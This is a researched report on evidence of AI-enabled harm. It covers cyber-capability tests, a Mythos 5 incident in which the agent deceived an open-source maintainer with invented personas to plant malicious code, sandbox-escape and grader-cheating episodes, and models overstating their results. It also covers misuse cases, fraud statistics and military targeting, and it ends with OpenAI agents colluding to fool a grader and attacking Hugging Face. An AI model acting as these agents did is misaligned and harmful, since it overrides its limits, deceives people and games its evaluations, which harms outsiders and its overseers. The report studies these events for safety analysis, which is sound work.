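The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

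AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate between 7% and 65%, and six with a rate between 26% and 88%, so the newer version may not have been twice as good. But even one success shows that the model can do the whole task, and an attacker who fails can often try again.

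Both simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no staff looking for intruders, and the models lost nothing by setting off alarms. The models also started inside the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. Anterola and colleagues call the 32-step test the best public stand-in for this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often a real crime would succeed. They calculate the chance of getting in as

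1 − (1 − chance of tricking an employee) × (1 − chance of exploiting a software flaw)

If each method has a 5% chance of working, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in. With a 60% chance of completing the attack from there, the overall chance of success is about 6%. That is a tenth of the test result, but an attacker who tried 20 companies would still have about a 70% chance of taking over at least one. Active defenders would lower these chances further, but the tests don't show by how much.

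The number of people who can use such a model also matters. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November.

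Models have done less well at inventing new ways to train AI. If they could do this unaided, AI might improve much faster, and people would have less time to respond to each new danger. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave two models a problem that people had recently solved with a new training method, without showing them the method. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results, which would mislead a company that relied on their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the problem.

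This was only one research problem, and models have done far better in mathematics. Testing a training method, unlike checking a proof, requires an expensive experiment, and the model then has to judge the result correctly. Someone planning a new kind of weapon would face the same difficulty, but an intruder on a computer network usually learns within seconds whether a step has worked.

### When a harmful shortcut is open

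An agent that can break into a network might never do so unless someone tells it to. To test whether an agent will break rules on its own, researchers give it a legitimate task and make doing something its instructions don't allow an easier way, or the only way, to finish.

In tests at Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 1.5% of runs. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. Most tasks do not force the model to choose between escaping and failing, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

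Models seem to break rules mostly when it helps them finish a task. AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In one case, according to CyberScoop, researchers had accidentally given a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the system testing it. By contrast, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of sabotage when researchers tested whether four models would undermine safety research while working as coding assistants. Sabotage would not have helped those models do what the researchers had asked.

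The most serious case came from a cybersecurity challenge that was not meant to measure conduct. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

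The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to stay off the public internet or to leave outsiders alone. A setup mistake also made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means in some runs, though Mythos 5 misbehaved in some of the correctly configured runs too.

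The 9 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. This supports the idea that copies of a model might work together without anyone arranging it. But these agents all had the same task, so the incident doesn't show that copies with conflicting tasks would cooperate.

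It is also weak evidence for Dung's premise that a misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. Mythos 5 deceived people to finish a test, and AISI found no attempt to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. However, the agent's limited aim of passing a test would not have reduced the harm to a maintainer from such an attack.

### What happened when AISI replayed the incident

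A natural explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. During the incident, it referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by restarting the task just before the attack, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

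When the researchers added about four pieces of evidence and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack was outside the task and would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 added pieces of evidence.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still far too often for a company that relies on the instruction to protect outsiders. But it suggests that companies should state what an agent may not do, rather than expect it to infer this from the harm it would cause.

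Mythos 5 often found a reason to believe that the maintainer was not real. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was probably an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants. Many human programmers use such assistants, so this conclusion did not follow. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training details needed to confirm it.

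The researchers tried the replay with seven models. All except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked after saying, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models. Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

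To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated challenges and ran eight models on them. In each, the model had already failed several times and could attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Main reason for stopping short |
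|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not permitted or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not permitted or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Not permitted or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not permitted or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not permitted or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might carry it out. OpenAI's two later models did attack more often.

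The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their conduct. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of runs and never attacks in those runs. If it attacks in 1% of all runs, it attacks in 20% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of its runs, so its score of 60% is probably a better guide to how it would behave outside a test.

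A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse than it otherwise would, since an attack on an imaginary person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were made up, so its 32% may be too high. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also harm real people. Anthropic found four other incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but it reached the real internet.

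### Why unreliable agents are both safer and more dangerous

An agent that makes frequent mistakes is bad at carrying out long plans, including harmful ones. Suppose all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time then succeeds at each step about 96.3% of the time. Raising that per-step rate to only about 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. At the higher rate, a plan ten times as long would still work only about 0.6% of the time. Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so they would fail at long plans less often than this calculation implies.

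The same mistakes cause accidents in ordinary work. If a company gives an agent 1,000 jobs a day, each with 32 steps, and the agent gets each step right 98.4% of the time, about 400 of those jobs will include at least one error. Most of these errors will be harmless, but in some cases the agent may delete a file or pay the wrong person.

Unreliability also hurts an honest company more than it hurts a criminal. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts, a criminal who makes five attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success, which may be all he needs. A company that needs five jobs all done correctly has only an 8% chance.

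In the study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 15 models released over about two years did two sets of tasks. One set involved research with a web browser and files. The other simulated customer service for an airline, where agents could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran every task five times and measured the consistency of the results by averaging

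(2*p* − 1)²

over all the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. This score rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success, because people can plan around an agent if they know which jobs it cannot do.

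Models became much more accurate over the two years but only slightly more reliable. They handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Newer models estimated their chances of being right more accurately on average, but on the research tasks they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. If an agent is right 90% of the time and can identify its own failures, a person has to check only one job in ten instead of all of them.

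The results on harmful errors were better. In the customer service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Most of the remaining violations were not severe, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues had another AI model judge the violations, and its judgments may contain errors. They used only 26 customer service tasks. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best.

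Better reliability therefore removes a safeguard against planned harm, but it also makes accidents less likely, as long as companies don't respond by trusting agents with more dangerous work.

### People under the same temptation

People also sometimes cheat for money. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). In a typical experiment, people rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. On average, participants across the experiments gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

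Nils Köbis and colleagues used a similar game to compare people with AI in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they could delegate the reporting to AI and set it a vague goal, such as making more money, only 12% to 16% were honest. The researchers also had people and AI models report rolls on someone else's behalf. When told to cheat as much as possible, the AI models were far more likely than the people to obey.

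The psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is closer to the replays, because its participants were meant to believe that they were harming someone. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 people kept giving what looked like electric shocks up to the maximum, although many protested. Like Mythos 5, they could recognise the harm and carry on. Milgram's results share a weakness with tests of AI, because subjects may act differently if they doubt that the harm is real. Gina Perry and colleagues examined Milgram's archive in 2020 and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse.

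None of these experiments repeated AISI's test with people. To do that, researchers would have to give professional security testers the same blocked task and open internet connection, then count how many attacked an outsider. The professionals would probably do so less often than Mythos 5, which did it in about a fifth of its runs, because they could lose their jobs or go to prison. But this is a guess, and it compares them with only one model under permissive conditions. They might attack outsiders more often than Opus 5.5.

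### From test results to actual harm

These tests mostly measure one term in the earlier formula for yearly harm, the chance that a task goes harmfully wrong. Researchers deliberately chose test situations that were difficult or tempting, so to estimate the number of incidents from a test result, we also need to know how often such situations occur.

If a million agents each did 100 tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 were impossible without escaping, Opus 5.5's escape rate of 1.5% would mean 150 attempted escapes a day. If only one task in 100 million were like that, there would be between five and six a year. The laboratory result is the same in both cases. AISI likewise says it cannot yet tell how likely the July behaviour is outside its tests.

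Tests that find no problem are also limited by the number of runs. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a harmful error, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%. To show that an agent makes fewer than one harmful error in ten million tasks, the rate in the earlier example, researchers would need about 30 million clean runs under realistic conditions.

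The amount of damage is even harder to estimate from a test, because researchers try to prevent any. If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code, the damage would have depended on how many people installed it and how quickly someone noticed. A security company might have caught the code within an hour, or it might have spread to thousands of businesses. A simulated maintainer has no users, so the replays cannot show which was more likely.

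## Recorded harm from people using AI

Real cases of misuse have victims, so they can show how much damage results when an AI system does what someone asked. The AI's share of the work ranges from writing one fake email to carrying out most of a computer break-in, and the person may make every decision or only a few.

### Break-ins

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data.

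The operators chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among copies of Claude. After that, they mostly gave approval, which Claude needed before it attacked a network it had studied, used stolen passwords to get further in, or settled on which data to take. Anthropic's shorter summary of the case puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

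These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied about 3% to 5% of the working time in these steps. Anthropic estimates a higher human share for the whole operation, 10% to 20% of the effort, presumably because people also had to set it up.

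Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and nobody has published an estimate of what the victims lost. The operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

The estimate of AI's share may be too high. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that outside security researchers doubted the attack had been so independent of people, and Anthropic had published no technical evidence that would let others check. Anthropic also saw only what happened on Claude. Any work the operators did by hand or with other software would reduce AI's true share.

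An unknown hacker apparently took far more data in Mexico. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the hacker had used Claude to attack the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state and city bodies, starting in December 2025. Gambit Security, the Israeli startup that found the evidence, said the hacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

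When the hacker claimed to be an authorised tester but asked for help hiding the traces, Claude at first objected that honest testers document their work. The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied detailed written instructions. Claude complied with most of the requests that followed, running thousands of commands on government networks. SOCRadar describes one episode in which Claude revised an attack program eight times in seven minutes.

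The hacker in Mexico left more decisions to AI than the spies had. The hacker wanted to collect the identities of government employees, but asked Claude where else to find them, and AI wrote reports recommending which internal systems to attack next. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, describes how Claude came across a server connected to the industrial systems of a water utility in Monterrey. The hacker had shown no interest in such systems, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no sign that the hacker ever reached the equipment that controls the water.

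The extent of the damage from the Mexican attack is disputed. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Dragos separately examined more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility, mostly AI-written programs, and confirmed the hacker had broken into the utility's office network. Even if the whole theft happened as Gambit describes, nobody knows what the hacker did with the data.

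Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which included two undergraduates and was probably based in Changsha, China, targeted about 50 organisations. The group's AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of these searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Another 13 agents collected military and political documents from public websites on a schedule, without supervision. The members mostly improved the software, read the results and stepped in when a break-in looked possible.

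Anthropic describes successful thefts or break-ins at three of the 50 organisations. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also gained enough access to a retailer's systems to change them. The students in the group weren't complete beginners. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Even so, a team this small could hardly have kept all these projects going a few years ago.

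| Operation | What AI did | What people decided | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work | Targets, when to attack, what to take | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Mexican government, 2025–26 | Wrote the tools and ran thousands of commands | The aim, and only some of the targets | 150 gigabytes reportedly stolen |
| Changsha group, 2026 | Searched for flaws and collected documents unattended | Which break-ins to pursue by hand | Three victims described among about 50 targets |
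| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Ran teams of agents that searched for weaknesses | Which political movement to attack, what to publish | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Rebuilt malware when antivirus software detected it, sorted stolen email | Each target | Over 300,000 identity records from one agency, email from at least eight organisations |

The last two rows also come from the September report. The activist, working alone, used stolen records that included health identifiers to build a searchable website where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement. The Russian operators chose every target themselves and still did at least as much damage as the groups that left more to AI.

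Anthropic concludes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The table fits that conclusion but cannot prove it, because Anthropic picked these cases for being notable or new, and because a break-in at one government agency may matter more than ten at small businesses.

### Fraud

Americans reported losing $893 million in 2025 in complaints that mentioned AI, according to the FBI. That is 4.3% of all internet crime losses reported to the FBI, or about 5% of the $17.7 billion it classes as fraud. These complaints made up only 2.2% of all complaints, but their average loss was about $40,000, almost twice the overall average.

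| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

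The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it contains a reference to AI. This rule misses victims who never noticed that AI was used. Someone who chats with a scammer online for months cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote the messages, and the FBI thinks many victims of fake investments don't realise how far AI was involved. The rule can also overcount. Someone who lost money on a fake fund that promised to trade with AI might mention AI in the complaint even if the criminals never used any. Fake investments account for 71% of the AI-related losses, so the overcount could be large.

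The Consumer Federation of America's higher estimate of $6.3 billion adds little evidence, because it looks like the FBI's count scaled up for crimes that victims never report. The Federation's estimates for AI fraud and for all online fraud are both about 7.1 times the FBI's figures. If the Federation did scale up the FBI's count, the two sources agree on AI's share, about 4%, because they use the same data.

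Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how much AI increased the losses. Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia run many of the largest investment scams, and they force trafficked workers to write to the victims. If a gang replaces those workers with chatbots and steals the same amount, the nearest-cause rule attributes the whole loss to AI, while the counterfactual rule attributes none of it to AI. AI adds to the loss only if the gang reaches more people or persuades more of them. Both are plausible. In the small experiment on romance scams, more people agreed to install an app for an AI than for a human operator.

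In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Their faces and voices were AI-generated, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million in 15 transfers. The criminals used AI for an old trick, impersonation, but they chose the company, invented the story and collected the money themselves. The loss was nearly as large as the total losses from AI-related email compromise that American businesses reported to the FBI in 2025.

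There is no reliable trend yet, because the FBI's comparison with earlier years has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all the recorded AI-related losses were new, they would explain only about a fifth of that rise. AI would explain all of this growth in fraud only if the true AI-related losses were nearly five times the recorded ones and none of them would have happened without AI.

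Computer break-ins hardly appear in these figures. Losses in data breach complaints that mentioned AI came to $4.3 million, and losses from AI-related ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, came to zero. A company that finds its files locked usually doesn't know what software the attackers used to get in.

### Influence campaigns

Language models have made propaganda very cheap to produce, but it can still fail to attract readers. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that used ChatGPT. The Record reported that the Iranian operators used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention. They did better by inventing seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also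 ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know who they were working for. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

Anthropic found the same pattern. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Hardly any real readers responded. By contrast, a Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for an established radio station, which broadcast them daily to real listeners.

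In laboratory tests, AI has beaten champion debaters at changing political opinions, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation. Outside the laboratory, propaganda campaigns seem to be limited by the difficulty of finding an audience, and those that found one did so through editors, radio stations and other people. This could change if chatbots that people already trust began to spread propaganda. The published cases also show how much attention campaigns received rather than how much harm they did, and a forged document that only a few officials see could do more damage than a million ignored comments.

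### Drones in Ukraine

AI may already play a part in thousands of war deaths, though nobody can say how many. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told The New York Times in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of Russian and Ukrainian casualties. If the same share applies to the 94,700 battle deaths in 2025, drones killed about 66,000 people that year. Casualties include the wounded, so the true number of deaths may be quite different.

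Most of those drones had little or no AI. Pilots wearing video goggles flew them by radio and chose what to hit. AI mainly helps at the end of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%.

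A pilot with ten ordinary drones would therefore hit one or two targets, while the same pilot with ten guided drones would hit seven or eight. The pilot makes the same decision in both cases, but the guided drones cause about five times as much destruction. The net effect on deaths is harder to work out, because an army that needs fewer drones for each target might attack more targets or just buy fewer drones, and the other side also adapts.

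As an illustration, if AI guided the last stretch of the attack in a tenth of the 66,000 deaths, that would be about 6,600 people, more than terrorists killed worldwide in 2025. Western companies were supplying tens of thousands of guidance kits that year while Ukraine was making millions of drones, so the real share was probably small then and has probably grown since.

Drones that pick their own targets are much rarer. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist in 2023 that its Saker Scout drones had already attacked without a person's command, but only on a small scale. Bondar found in 2025 that people still chose the targets in nearly all attacks. Besides law and ethics, a practical reason is that both armies use similar vehicles, which software can easily confuse.

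### Target lists in Gaza

The dispute in Gaza is about the use of AI to choose targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described an AI system called Lavender that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. They said that it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

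The Israeli military denied this and said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and said military rules require an analyst to examine each target independently. Officers under pressure could have ignored these rules, so the two accounts are partly compatible. But the accounts conflict on what the system did, and no outside investigator has had access to the system.

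By the officers' numbers, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At two hours each, the same list would take 37 years. An army that wants to strike everyone on the list within weeks must therefore either assign hundreds of analysts to it or shorten the checks.

If 10% of the names were wrong, the full list would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. If a 20-second check caught one mistake in ten, about 3,330 mistakes would remain, and the army could still say that a person had reviewed every case.

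In the officers' account, people, not AI, made the decisions that led to much of the killing. The officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant, and often bombed suspects at home with their families. The military said it judged each strike individually and did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians. A general rule like the one the officers described can matter more than any single approval. If a commander raises the number of civilian deaths permitted per strike from 5 to 15 and the army then carries out 1,000 strikes, the change permits up to 10,000 more deaths.

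### Deciding and approving

"Human in the loop" can mean a person who decides or one who only approves. A person who decides compares several options, using some evidence from outside the machine, and nothing happens until they choose. A person who only approves gets one finished proposal, usually with a summary written by the system that produced it, and agreeing is the easiest thing to do.

One way to tell whether a human reviewer is really deciding is to ask how much the results would change without the review. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are mistakes. A reviewer who rejects 80 of the mistakes and few of the other proposals is making real decisions, but if the reviewer approves 998 of the 1,000, the results would be almost the same without the review. An army could measure this by mixing known mistakes into the proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch.

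Quick approval is much less risky for an attacker than for an army that wants to spare civilians. If the spies who used Claude approved an attack on the wrong server, the attack failed and they lost little, but a hasty approval in a war can kill a family. The approver also matters when the order is criminal. Soldiers have stopped coups by refusing orders, but a reviewer who sees one line of text every 20 seconds has little chance to notice that something is wrong.

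Governments have so far promised only that a person will be involved. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

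Bessent's wording would allow the 20-second check that the Israeli officer described, because a person was involved. The Chinese wording sounds stricter but does not define control. A narrower promise is easier to apply. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders would make that decision very rarely, so nobody would need to approve thousands of cases a day.

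### Has less human direction meant more damage?

In the best-documented break-ins, people now make only a few decisions, mostly about the aim, the targets and what to do with the results. The Mexican case suggests that AI is starting to choose the targets too. People's role varies more in war. Drone pilots in Ukraine still choose nearly all their targets, but in the officers' account of Gaza, people approved targets that a machine had chosen. Records of fraud rarely describe how criminals divide the work with AI, so they can't show whether that division has changed.

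There is much less evidence that having people make fewer decisions has led to more damage. People did worse things with computers before AI could help much. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. In February 2025 hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, and investigators have not linked it to AI agents. The amount stolen was larger than all the AI-related losses Americans reported to the FBI that year.

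A greater danger is that each person can run more attacks. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work that an attack requires, the same team has time for five to ten times as many. In the espionage example, an operator who spent ten minutes for every four hours of Claude's work could in principle keep about 24 such attacks going at once. Total damage would then rise even if no single attack became worse, unless automation made attacks much less likely to succeed. A team that ran five times as many attacks but succeeded in 4% of them instead of 20% would have the same number of victims.

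Anthropic has reported cases in which a single operator had dozens of victims at once, so at least some attackers have gained from using AI. One affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Whether such attacks have raised total losses is unknown, because victims rarely report what they lost or learn how the attackers worked.

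The record also has large gaps. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, and OpenAI can see how they use ChatGPT, but neither can follow an attacker who switches to the other company's model. In the Mexican case, Dragos found that the hacker had used OpenAI's models to process stolen data, while OpenAI told Claims Journal that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Only one of the attacks in the September report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, used Anthropic's most capable models, so the record provides little evidence of what criminals could do with them.

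Detection also depends partly on luck. Gambit found the Mexican breach because the hacker had left long conversations with Claude where anyone online could read them. A more careful hacker might have escaped notice, and one who ran an open-weight model on a private computer would have left no conversations for an AI company to find.

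## Recorded harm from AI that nobody directed

Software caused large accidental losses long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes after a technician updated only seven of the firm's eight order-handling servers. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but nobody acted on them. An obsolete function on the eighth server then started up again and kept sending orders, because it received no signal that customers' orders had already been filled. Staff guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the other seven servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way. The system made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight agreed to a takeover before the end of the year.

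Two years earlier, on May 6, 2010, a fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts that track American share prices. The program sold faster when trading was heavier, regardless of price. Trading programs at other firms began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which increased trading and made the seller's program speed up. It finished in about 20 minutes, though an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours. At the worst point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. This "flash crash" erased around $1 trillion of share value, most of which returned within about half an hour. American regulators attributed the crash to this chain of events, and prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed large fake orders.

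None of these programs was intelligent. Much of the damage in the flash crash could be reversed. The exchange's computers paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, which stopped their fall. Stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but Knight had to keep most of its trades.

A trading program repeats its mistake until someone stops it, but an AI agent can also look for a way around whatever is stopping it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

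### The test OpenAI set

The fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

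OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did about 95% of what followed. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Under the instructions, any other method counted as a failure. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have.

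The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw doesn't actually let anyone in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. That share is probably lower than the designers' estimate because OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so agents could pass some impossible tasks by cheating.

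A human tester would eventually have told someone that a task was broken. The agents rarely gave up, and some had large enough budgets to keep trying for days. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

### How 700 agents came to attack another company

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal software store that all the agents could reach. Others found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% took part.

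The agents solved their original problem within hours by working out how to calculate the hidden data for any task from published material. They could have submitted that data and passed. But they had also read the research paper describing the test, and concluded from it that a grader would check whether they had used the right flaw. OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents spent the next several days trying to fool it, which did not improve their scores.

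The agents organised this work much as a company would. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others asked agents that had little time left to run risky experiments for the benefit of the rest. Several agreed, and some crashed as a result.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the grader. On July 10 an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. Other agents then stopped their other work and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, and the total reached about 700.

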